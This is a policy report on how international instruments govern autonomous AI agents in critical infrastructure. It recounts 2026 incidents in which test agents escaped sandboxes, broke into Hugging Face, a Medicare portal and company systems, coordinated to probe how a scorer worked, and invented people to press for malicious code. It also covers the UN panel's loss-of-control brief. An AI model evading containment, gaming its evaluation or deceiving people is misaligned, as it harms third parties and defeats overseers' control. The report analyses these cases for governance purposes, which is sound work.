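# International rules for autonomous AI agents in critical infrastructure: what existing instruments cover and what they omit

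## What is an autonomous agent in critical infrastructure, and what counts as an international rule?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions through software tools or machines, with limited human supervision. Critical infrastructure means the systems and services whose failure would seriously harm public safety, health or the economy, such as electricity, water and telecommunications. In a May 2026 notice, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) described agentic AI as increasingly integrated into "mission-critical environments". Whether any international rule governs an agent's actions in critical infrastructure as they happen depends partly on how the terms are defined, and several have no settled definition.

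### From model to agent

A model is the trained core of an AI product. A language model on its own only takes in text and produces text. The European Union's AI law calls a model that can competently perform many different tasks a "general-purpose AI model", and most of the agents now under discussion run on one. A system is the model plus the software around it. Six cybersecurity agencies from five countries list the parts in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026): a language model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows.

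A tool is any function that the agent can call, such as a database query or a command to a machine. If a model produces the words "open breaker 14", the surrounding software turns them into a command, which reaches the breaker only if the agent has permission to send it. An agent's permissions therefore matter as much as its intelligence. An agent that misjudges the state of the grid can move equipment if it has permission to operate the breaker, but not if it may only read substation data. The Australian Signals Directorate lists "action and execution privileges" among an agent's key attributes, along with its goals and the statistical model that selects its actions.

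A runtime control is a limit, check or stop that works while the agent is acting, which excludes tests before release and written risk assessments. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a synthesis by researchers, AI developers and government bodies, explains that this distinction matters for agents in particular because they carry out many steps with little supervision, and testing before deployment is a weak guide to what they will do in operation. Its examples of controls include permissions limited to the task, continuous comparison of the agent's behaviour with a baseline, human approval before irreversible actions, and a kill switch that the agent cannot tamper with. The contributors call these findings exploratory and acknowledge that developers and governments agree less here than in older areas of AI risk.

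There is no agreed definition of "agent" either. An OECD report from February 2026 identifies around ten definitions, according to *Agentic AI* (2026), an article by the French data protection authority, CNIL. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* distinguishes an AI agent from "agentic AI", by which it generally means several coordinated agents that divide up a task and work on it over a long period. A rule for infrastructure would have to cover both, since a grid company might install one agent or a group of them.

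The EU AI Act's *Article 3* has about seventy definitions, but none of "agent", even after the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. Agents can still fall under the Act, because its term "AI system" covers machine-based systems with varying levels of autonomy whose outputs "can influence physical or virtual environments", such as a command to a circuit breaker. It is harder to say whether duties that apply to so broad a category suit both machines that advise and machines that act.

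### Providers, deployers and infrastructure operators

The EU AI Act also defines two of the three roles that matter here. A provider develops an AI model or system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. The third role, the infrastructure operator, is the body that runs the essential service. The Act uses "operator" differently, as a collective term for providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. A company that only rents out the computers on which an agent runs appears to fit none of these roles.

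One company can hold several roles. A grid company that buys an agent is both deployer and infrastructure operator, and if it builds the agent and puts it into service under its own name, it is also the provider. If someone else's agent breaks into its network, the grid company is only the infrastructure operator, and it may never have heard of the agent's provider or deployer.

### Critical infrastructure and operational technology

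The AI Act uses the legal definition of critical infrastructure in the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2557* (2022), usually known as the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. Article 2 of the directive defines it as any asset, facility, equipment, network or system, or part of one, that is necessary for an essential service. An essential service is one that is crucial for vital societal functions, economic activities, public health and safety, or the environment.

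The European Union has a common definition of a critical entity, but it left each member state to identify its own in eleven sectors by 17 July 2026. An entity qualifies if it provides an essential service, if it operates and has its infrastructure on that state's territory, and if an incident would significantly disrupt the service. To judge whether a disruption would be significant, a government considers, among other things, how many people rely on the service and whether the effects would cross a border. The directive's preamble records that some member states had treated similar types of entity as critical while others had not. Since this happened in a union with common legislation, there is little reason to expect a uniform list worldwide. An international rule that protects "critical infrastructure" without specifying what that includes will protect whatever each government puts on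 its list.

Such an entity usually has two kinds of computing. Office systems handle email, billing and the website. Operational technology is the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as valves, pumps and breakers. An agent that makes an error in the billing system can lose data and money, though a backup may restore most of the data. An error in operational technology has physical effects, sometimes within a fraction of a second, and a backup cannot undo damage such as a burst pipe. The two kinds of network are often connected, so an agent that starts in the office systems may reach the operational technology.

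### Three ways an agent meets infrastructure

Usually, the infrastructure operator installs the agent. Everyone involved wants the system to work, and the danger comes from error, poor design or excessive permissions. This calls for safety rules much like those for other industrial equipment. The rules should specify what the provider must build, what the operator may allow the agent to do and must supervise, and how the operator should fall back to safe operation if the agent fails.

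In other cases a person directs an agent against the infrastructure. Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to attack 30 entities around the world in September 2025. According to the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*, Anthropic counted a "handful of successful intrusions" and said 80% to 90% of the operations ran without human intervention. These figures are the company's own and cover targets in general, not only infrastructure. The legal situation is still familiar because a person intended the harm, and rules can forbid that person's conduct. Criminal law applies where the attacker is a private person, and the law between states applies where a government is behind the attack.

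The third possibility is that an agent enters a system without anyone having told it to. An Australian case from August 2026 is a very low-stakes example. A user asked an AI assistant to book gym classes. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), which relies on reporting by ABC News, the agent made changes in the booking system that the user had not approved, reserving classes outside the permitted period and removing another customer from a waiting list. The agent could not undo this. Agents also broke into real companies' systems in 2026, with far more at stake. A ban on hacking fits such cases badly because offences of unauthorised access usually require intent, and no person intended the access. It could help to require the provider and the deployer to contain the agent, notice when it leaves its task, and stop it.

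This division resembles the one in the International AI Safety Report 2026, which sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into misuse, malfunction and systemic risks, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. But that scheme sorts harms by their cause. For writing rules, it is more useful to ask who brought the agent into contact with the infrastructure, since that person or company is the natural one to regulate. These categories can overlap. An attacker can take over an agent that the infrastructure operator installed, for instance by hiding instructions in the data it reads, and an installed agent can move from its own network into a neighbouring one.

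### What kinds of rule there are

International instruments differ in whom they bind, and much confusion about AI governance comes from treating them alike.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The states that have joined it | The state must stop the breach and repair the harm; an international court can rule if it has jurisdiction |
| EU regulation | Governments, companies and people within its scope, directly | Authorities can order corrections and, where the regulation provides for them, penalties follow |
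| EU directive | Member states, which must achieve its result through national law | The European Commission can take the state to the EU's Court of Justice; companies answer under national law |
| UN General Assembly resolution | As a rule, nobody | No legal sanction; other governments may object |
| Voluntary norm | Nobody | Criticism and loss of trust |
| Technical standard | Nobody, until a law or contract makes it compulsory | Whatever that law or contract provides |

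The UN Security Council, unlike the General Assembly, can adopt decisions that bind all member states. General international law binds states without any signature because it rests on practice that they accept as law. An EU regulation is international only in a limited sense. It applies directly in 27 countries and can bind foreign companies that sell there, but it imposes no duties on governments outside the Union.

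The gap between states and companies matters most for agents, since companies build nearly all of them. *AI Agents & Global Governance*, from the AI policy non-profit Partnership on AI, notes that international law does not directly bind companies. A treaty reaches them only when a state that has joined it passes and enforces its own law. *Governing AI Agents Globally*, written by contributors from the same organisation and published by Just Security, explains that when a state breaks its obligations, an injured state can go to an international court or take countermeasures, such as sanctions, and the Security Council can act. However, no central body enforces the law, and geopolitical divisions often paralyse the Council. Agents add a further difficulty because their actions are not directly attributable to a state, and state responsibility usually concerns foreseeable harm.

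Non-binding instruments are still useful. Just Security argues that agents acting online already fall under the UN's voluntary norms for state behaviour in cyberspace, so governments need not start from nothing. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) notes that technical standards are more voluntary than regulation and often more precise. One of its examples, ISO/IEC TS 8200:2024, covers whether people can observe an automated system, take control from it in time and verify that they are able to. A regulation may simply require "human oversight", but engineers need the detail in the standard, and a legislature can make that detail compulsory by referring to it.

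### The grid example

The following case is hypothetical. A company in country A builds an agent on a general-purpose AI model and sells it under its own name. The agent runs in a data centre in country B. A grid company in country C uses it to balance load, which means keeping supply and demand equal from moment to moment, and to switch equipment, which means opening and closing the breakers that connect parts of the network. Country D imports electricity over lines from C. A faulty sensor shows an overload that does not exist, and the agent opens the breakers on the link to D. This looks like a sensible precaution for C, but D loses a large share of its supply within seconds, and part of the country loses power.

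The company in A can change the agent but does not see the grid. The data centre in B can switch off the servers, but this might make things worse unless the equipment in C then returns to a fallback state, the safe condition it enters when the agent stops or fails. The grid company in C can withdraw the agent's permissions. D suffers the harm but has no control over any of this.

Sharma and Pursiainen, two researchers at the Arctic University of Norway, show why requiring a human decision every time would not work for both jobs. Load balancing at the scale of milliseconds is one of their standard cases for full automation, within fixed safety limits, because people are physically too slow. They say a person should approve network reconfiguration before it happens. The same agent may therefore need a different control for each job.

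The cross-border arrangement is plausible. AI Frontiers' *The Challenges of Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports that in an index of 67 agents, 67% of the developers were in the United States and 12% in China. The figures date from early 2025, but if the distribution is still similar, grid companies in other countries will often buy agents from abroad. The example does not specify which of the four countries belong to the EU, because the legal answer depends on membership. The same blackout in D could also have happened because an attacker directed a different agent at C's breakers, or because an agent working on an unrelated task in A gained access to them on its own. The people potentially liable would then be different.

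### Six questions for every instrument

Applied to the grid example, six questions bring out what a given instrument does and where it stops.

1. **Whom does it bind?** An instrument that binds only states leaves the companies in A, B and C to national law, which may differ in each country or not exist.

2. **Does it reach infrastructure?** Some instruments deal with AI and never mention essential services. Others protect essential services but apply only to entities that a government has designated.

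3. **Does it govern actions at runtime?** A duty to test the model in A before its release does not hold back the command to the breaker in C. A duty to keep a working stop, or to obtain approval before switching, might.

4. **Does it prohibit anything?** Many instruments require people to assess and reduce risk, which still permits the activity if they do so properly. A red line is a prohibition that no expected benefit can override, whether it forbids a use by people or a behaviour of the system.

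5. **Who checks?** It could be the provider itself, a national authority, another state or an international body. Voluntary disclosure has been thin so far: AI Frontiers reports that in the 2025 index fewer than 20% of developers had disclosed a formal safety policy, and fewer than 10% had reported an external safety evaluation.

6. **What follows a breach?** The consequence might be a fine in C, an order to withdraw the agent, or a claim by D for reparation. Under a voluntary norm it might be a critical statement at the United Nations, with D left to pay for the damage.

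## What have agents done to real systems without authorization?

In 2026 AI agents repeatedly entered computer systems without permission. Most of the well-documented cases happened while an AI company or a testing organisation was training or evaluating a model, with no customer involved. A law that applies only once a product goes on sale could therefore have missed them. The agents reached websites, cloud servers and software repositories. Published accounts from developers and testers describe no agent reaching operational technology, so they contain no real counterpart to the grid example.

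### The break-in at Hugging Face

The largest case is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI wrote in its August 2026 technical report that it ran the test in a sandbox, an environment intended to be separate from the public internet, and disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also has a commercial version, also took part. The agents were instructed to break into designated test targets, but some got onto the public internet on 8 July and broke into parts of Hugging Face's live infrastructure between 11 and 13 July.

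Agents ran their own commands on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, gained full control of at least one machine, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single worker to administrative access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face found the agents had accessed only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with security tests, so the harm to customers seems to have been small. California, which sued OpenAI in November, alleges that Hugging Face's entire security team spent two weeks on the clean-up, according to HCC's *Californie klaagt OpenAI aan na reeks cyberincidenten met AI-agenten*.

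The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of errors in the test, and they were looking for a way to pass anyway. METR concluded that they attacked mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked. The agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack lay outside their assigned tasks. METR's investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, which could redact non-public information, and they relied heavily on AI tools to read the transcripts. They did not check OpenAI's own report.

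Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, nine days after the break-in began, OpenAI told Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents had probably been involved. OpenAI had earlier signs of trouble. During training runs in May, agents left one another messages and used Hugging Face login tokens that had leaked online, and an OpenAI team observed some of the messages and forbidden internet access. After an alert on 27 June, on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken over an internal software service and took it offline, but cyber tests resumed two days later. A duty to stop and report at the first serious sign could therefore have applied about six weeks before the break-in.

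### The Australian Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent was only supposed to look up public spending on medicines, whereas the agents at Hugging Face had been instructed to hack something. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* describes the task as part of an internal test. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, the agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister as saying that the agent chose to "scale the fence" after the portal blocked its access to certain information.

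The agent read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records, and the portal normally gives researchers aggregated data. Ministers called the impact relatively minor. This was hardly an attack on critical infrastructure, since losing a statistics site does not stop anyone from getting medical care, but it shows that an ordinary research task can lead to unauthorized access to a government system.

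The delay was much longer than at Hugging Face. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the timeline from emails tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August but did not notify Services Australia, the agency responsible, until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. OpenAI sent the notice to a public inbox for security tips, and the agency's staff saw it a day and a half later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office did not learn of the breach until 19 September.

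OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He now thinks it is better to tell people even when the information is incomplete, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that the agency might never have discovered the breach without the email. OpenAI has confirmed that its agents accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five Australian government websites.

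### Other break-ins during tests

OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the model was told in each case to find a hidden piece of data on another machine, in a simulation without internet access. The test environment did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied it.

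In the first incident, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from a real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems during the hour or so it was available. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to go further into that company's infrastructure. In the third, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Opus 4.7 reached the same conclusion and continued, while Mythos 5 persuaded itself that the conclusion was wrong. Anthropic warns against inferring a trend from three uncontrolled cases.

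The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic identified all three on 24 July and notified the organisations on 27 July, so the first victim was not told for at least almost three months. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything.

In a very similar case with the same testing company, OpenAI's models broke into a real website that had the same name as a fictional target, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). OpenAI also attributes the open connection to a misconfigured test environment. The evidence about Google is weaker. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?*, a second-hand list of incidents, includes a May incident in which a Gemini model accessed three companies' systems from a misconfigured sandbox. The entry doesn't give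 the model's instruction or the date anyone told the companies.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked agents to solve a security challenge in a simulated network. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI deliberately gave them internet access so that they could download tools, and had the developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off. Across 122 runs with seven models, it found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 runs. Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 included at least one such action, compared with one of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol.

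In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledges that harm was sometimes narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert. The actions began on 25 July. Security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, and the team stopped every run within an hour. AISI notified GitHub, the platform involved, before publishing its findings on 4 August.

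These percentages do not measure how often agents misbehave in general. AISI's agents had an open connection and a hard task, and the task's wording sometimes wrongly implied that no permitted solution existed. Anthropic's six runs come from a much larger set, most of which may have had no route to the internet.

### How many more cases there are

No reliable total exists, partly because people count different things. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations about its agents' activity by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). California's complaint alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents in more than 80 cases, of which the company had made 27 public. No court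 has tested these allegations, and not every loss of control is a successful attack. For instance, Fortune (2026) describes OpenAI agents under evaluation that took over a wiki site and used it as a message board to share tips on cheating.

California alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent in a training run left its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within minutes, but the run allegedly continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in. That delay would be far too long for an agent connected to a power grid.

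### What agents can do in simulated networks

Testers measure hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulations of real networks. The results suggest that even older, freely available models are a concern. University of Toronto researchers used an open model from 2025 to build a worm, a program that spreads by itself. In a test network, it found known weaknesses, adapted and moved from machine to machine, according to CBINEWS's *自主AI攻击逼近"动能灾难"红线，关键基础设施安全拉响警报* (2026). Sabin (2026) reported in October, in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, that new research had found improvement in AI's ability to hack industrial systems.

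Success on a range does not translate directly into success against a power company. A simulated network may have no staff watching it, and its equipment is usually simpler than what a real plant has accumulated over decades. Tests with safeguards switched off also measure the most a model can do, rather than what a customer would see. But a range can also understate the danger. METR found that the agents in the Hugging Face case, which involved a real company with real defences, reached milestones together that they could not have reached alone. A test that scores each agent separately would miss this.

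Its servers were still ordinary cloud computers. To open a particular breaker, an attacker has to understand the equipment and the process behind it. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, argues in CBINEWS that industrial systems used to be protected because so few attackers had this specialised knowledge, and that agents now provide it on demand. His argument is plausible, but neither the break-ins nor the Toronto experiment tested it.

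### Agents in the hands of operators and attackers

The break-ins also provide little information about the agents that infrastructure operators install themselves. CISA's May 2026 notice points to growing use but gives no number. Conventional software has balanced electricity supply and demand for decades, so automation in a control room is not evidence of AI agents. Anthropic has opened a research preview of a specification for agents that operate physical devices, and its first users are research laboratories and advanced manufacturers. This suggests that connecting general-purpose agents to machinery is still at an early stage, though the evidence comes from only one developer.

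There is more evidence of attackers using agents against infrastructure. CBINEWS, relying on foreign media reports, describes a campaign in early July in which people used open-source agents to break into government systems, a nuclear safety regulator and at least seven energy companies, and stole data and credentials. The same article reports that there is no evidence of AI in a series of attacks on small American water systems, so not every attack on a utility in 2026 should be counted as an AI incident. Many of those water systems had left their controllers on the internet with default or weak passwords.

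There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an AI agent causing a physical outage. Several large disruptions in November led to speculation about AI agents, including from the US homeland security secretary, but investigators and companies found ordinary causes. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* lists a router installation at the Federal Aviation Administration, a software bug at JPMorgan Chase and a network-capacity problem at Microsoft.

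Agents have disrupted software services, however. Their activity made one of OpenAI's internal services unavailable on 4 July. California also alleges that agents uploaded thousands of packages to RubyGems, a public code repository, and that the load forced its maintainers to suspend new registrations. No one had told the agents to disrupt anything in either case. An agent that overloads a system while pursuing another goal is a realistic model for an infrastructure accident, perhaps more so than one that sets out to cause a blackout.

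### Would a rule based on deployment have applied?

In the cases of Hugging Face, the Medicare portal, Anthropic's three organisations and the AISI runs, the agents were in development or testing. A rule that takes effect only when a provider sells an agent or a customer starts using it would come too late for such cases. AISI also warns of harm from capable agents in internal research settings, where they may act beyond their authorised scope.

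This inference calls for caution, partly because companies found these cases where they looked for them. OpenAI reviewed its training and evaluation runs, and Anthropic reviewed its cyber evaluations. Similar incidents among customers could be common but missing from the record, because customers may not keep full transcripts or may not want to publish them. The Australian gym booking shows that agents also exceed their permissions in everyday use.

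Developers also argue that test conditions were unusual. Anthropic maintains that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what happened, and OpenAI says the kind of system-level checks it uses in production would have detected the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. If so, customers face less danger than these incidents suggest, but that is a reason to regulate the tests, where the safeguards were off. In Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, rejects the idea of rogue AI and blames "extremely lax" sandbox security. Rules can address lax security whether or not the agents went rogue.

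"Before release" is also not quite accurate for every case, because GPT-5.6 had a commercial version as well as the one under test. A law that attached duties to a model from its first sale might cover later tests of that model, depending on the wording. Whether the EU AI Act covers internal testing depends on the Act's definitions. The gap is clearest for the internal research model at Hugging Face, because OpenAI never planned to sell it.

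The duties could instead start whenever a highly capable agent runs with access to tools or a network, including during training. This would cover the main incidents, but it could also burden the tests governments and companies use to learn what a model can do. AISI gave its agents internet access to make the results realistic. Lighter duties on containment and monitoring might avoid most of this problem.

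Another option is for a significant unprompted breach of an agent's limits to trigger a duty to stop it and notify those affected. Such a duty could have shortened the 83 days in the Medicare case, or at least the 29 days after OpenAI had recorded the breach. It would not prevent the first break-in, and it depends on someone noticing. Finding incidents later is hard even for a company with OpenAI's resources. Its search for past incidents covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day, according to Information Age.

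The table shows how these triggers apply to the cases if the rule covers the country and organisation involved. "Release" means sale or first supply to customers.

| Case | Phase | Release | Capable agent runs with tools | Unauthorized act occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked Hugging Face tokens, May | Training | No, if the model is unreleased | Yes | Yes |
| Medicare portal, June | Internal evaluation | No, if the model is unreleased | Yes | Yes |
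| Hugging Face break-in, July | Internal evaluation | No for the research model; possibly for GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's three organisations, from April | Evaluation with an outside partner | Depends on the model and its release date | Yes | Yes |
| Google's Gemini, May (second-hand report) | Apparently testing | Unclear | Yes, if capable enough | Yes |
| AISI's runs, July | Government evaluation | Depends on whether the rule covers test versions | Yes | Yes, if failed attempts count |
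| Outside chatbot, September (alleged) | Training | No, if the model is unreleased | Yes | Yes, if leaving the sandbox counts |
| Gym booking, August | Customer use | Yes | Only if the threshold is low | Yes, if exceeding a user's permission counts |
| Energy companies, July (second-hand report) | Use by attackers | Yes for the model's provider, if open models count | Yes, if capable enough, but attackers would ignore it | Yes, but not as an unprompted breach |

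## What do UN resolutions and other non-binding principles ask of those who deploy agents?

Most international texts on AI predate the break-ins of 2026. The ones with the widest support are soft law, meaning governments agreed on the wording without taking on a legal duty. They recommend testing, human oversight and incident reporting for AI in general, but contain very little about systems that act on their own.

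### Resolution 78/265

In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems*. According to the United Nations, the United States introduced the text and the Assembly adopted it without a vote.

Each numbered paragraph of a resolution, called an operative paragraph, opens with a verb that shows how strongly the Assembly feels about what follows. Here the Assembly "resolves" to narrow digital divides and promote safe AI, "calls upon" governments to help developing countries, and "encourages" governments to develop regulation. Other paragraphs open with "recognizes", "acknowledges" or "looks forward", and none of the 13 opens with "decides".

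The sixth paragraph contains the measures most relevant to agents, but it only "encourages" governments to take them, "where appropriate" and in line with national priorities. They include finding and reducing risks before deployment, monitoring them throughout a system's life, and investing in safeguards, including physical security. The paragraph also promotes human oversight, but its main example is the review of automated decisions, which can correct a rejected loan application but comes too late to stop a breaker from opening.

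The fifth paragraph comes closest to a prohibition. It calls upon governments and others to "refrain from or cease" using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights. A long blackout can endanger life and health, but the paragraph gives no test for deciding when a risk is undue, and the words "calls upon" create no duty to stop using a system.

The resolution is broader than many product laws in that its definition of an AI system's life cycle includes development, evaluation and testing, the phases in which most of the documented break-ins of 2026 happened. Its reporting provisions are less useful. It asks governments to encourage ways for end-users and outsiders to report incidents, which brings information to the developer, but in the Medicare case Services Australia needed information from the developer. The resolution also encourages organisations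 with a role in a system's life cycle to share information, but the victim of a break-in usually has no such role.

### The Global Digital Compact and resolution 79/325

Governments adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a broad declaration on international cooperation. The Compact uses "we commit" and "we will", which are firmer than "encourages", but its commitments are still political rather than legally binding. On AI, governments committed to promoting transparency, accountability and robust human oversight, and to creating a scientific panel and a global dialogue.

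Resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), set up both bodies in August 2025. It also passed without a vote, according to UN General Assembly records. The Assembly uses much stronger verbs in this resolution ("establishes", "decides", "requests" and "requires"), but it uses them to direct the UN's own institutions. Its requirements apply only to candidates for the Panel, who must disclose conflicts of interest and commit to taking part in the Panel's work.

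The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. Its annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and it can also produce thematic briefs. Governments, companies and others meet for up to two days a year at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance to discuss topics such as safe systems and human oversight. The resolution gives neither the Panel nor the Dialogue the power to inspect a company, demand its records or order anyone to stop an agent.

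Both resolutions exclude military AI, and a negotiating draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), describes the Compact's commitments as excluding it too. This leaves a sizeable gap for infrastructure, because a grid company and a military cyber unit can run agents on the same model, but the texts cover only the grid company's agents. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the first Dialogue that "AI does not respect that line", according to *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Donmez, 2026).

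### What the Panel has said about agents

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026), published on 1 July, describes the Panel's mandate as strictly scientific and non-political. Rudaw quotes the report as saying, "There are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". The Panel added that evidence of such violations was accumulating and that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems were lacking. It also found that safety tools often depend on limited test data that companies choose to disclose, according to The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*. A grid company that buys an agent has the same difficulty, because it usually knows only what the provider discloses about its tests.

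The first thematic brief, on the Hugging Face break-in, followed on 21 September. In its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI defines loss of control as a situation where people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The Panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, named three conditions that can lead to it: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had come together in a real system that summer. The Panel argues that stopping this incident does not prove people could stop more capable agents, but it does not predict a severe loss of control.

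The brief distinguishes between a system that makes mistakes and one that competently pursues the wrong goal. Better planning and problem-solving can reduce mistakes but may make a system with the wrong goal more dangerous. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the relevant passages, along with a list of what failed at once: network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response. The agent in the grid example has the same goal as the grid company but makes a mistake because of a false sensor reading, so research on misaligned goals would help little there. Layered safeguards would help with both kinds of failure.

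Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the Panel treats a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and sidelines established rules on corporate liability. They also criticise the Panel's choice of case and lack of transparency. The objection about oversight has some force, since OpenAI had warning signs weeks before the break-in and carried on testing. But the Panel acknowledges that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked and calls this the immediate lesson. A law could hold a company liable for poor containment without establishing why its agents tried to escape.

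The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI made no recommendations in its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. On its page for the brief, the Panel says it reviewed approaches from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for decision-makers. It also gives a reason for international reporting: no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern.

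### What the UN meetings can decide

The first Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026. Donmez reports that its co-chair Rein Tammsaar counted more than 4,000 participants, over 1,500 written submissions and representatives from 170 countries. Guterres called there for a pledge on children's safety. Under resolution 79/325, the formal result of each Dialogue is a summary drafted by the two co-chairs. The summary can record what participants said about agents, but it does not bind governments.

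The Assembly's informal plenary planned for 15 December 2026 has even less scope, because governments cannot adopt a resolution at an informal meeting. They can ask about agents in power grids, suggest a topic for a future brief or announce a proposal. The meeting is probably one of the updates provided for in resolution 79/325, under which the Panel's co-chairs brief the Assembly up to twice a year and hear governments' views. In an automatic transcript from the United Nations (2026), the Assembly's then president opens a similar meeting on 19 June "to hear briefing" on the Panel.

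A formal plenary of the General Assembly is due to vote in December on a Russian draft resolution that supports the work of the Panel and the Dialogue. The Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic matters, approved the draft on 24 November by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). The draft warns against letting a handful of companies and states monopolise AI, and it also excludes military use, according to Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026). Both reports rely on Russian officials for their account of the text.

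The second Dialogue will be in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs are the UN ambassadors of South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, according to The Korea Times' *S. Korea's UN envoy named co-chair of global AI governance dialogue* (2026). Unlike their predecessors, they are tasked with holding consultations among governments to "agree on common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) proposes that they use the Panel's work to guide these consultations.

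A common understanding could list agents in critical infrastructure as a priority, or recommend that victims of an agent's break-in be notified promptly. It would then inform a high-level review of the Compact at the Assembly's session that begins in September 2027, where governments may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue on their present terms. None of this can create a legal duty for a provider or deployer.

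### UNESCO, the OECD and the G7

Three older instruments cover control in more detail. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. It recommends that a human make the final determination where a decision may have effects that are irreversible or hard to reverse, or consequences for life and death. It also asks governments to ensure that a person or an existing legal entity is always responsible for what an AI system does. Under that principle, a grid company could not answer a complaint by blaming the agent. The Recommendation's clearest prohibitions concern social scoring and mass surveillance, which have little to do with running a power grid.

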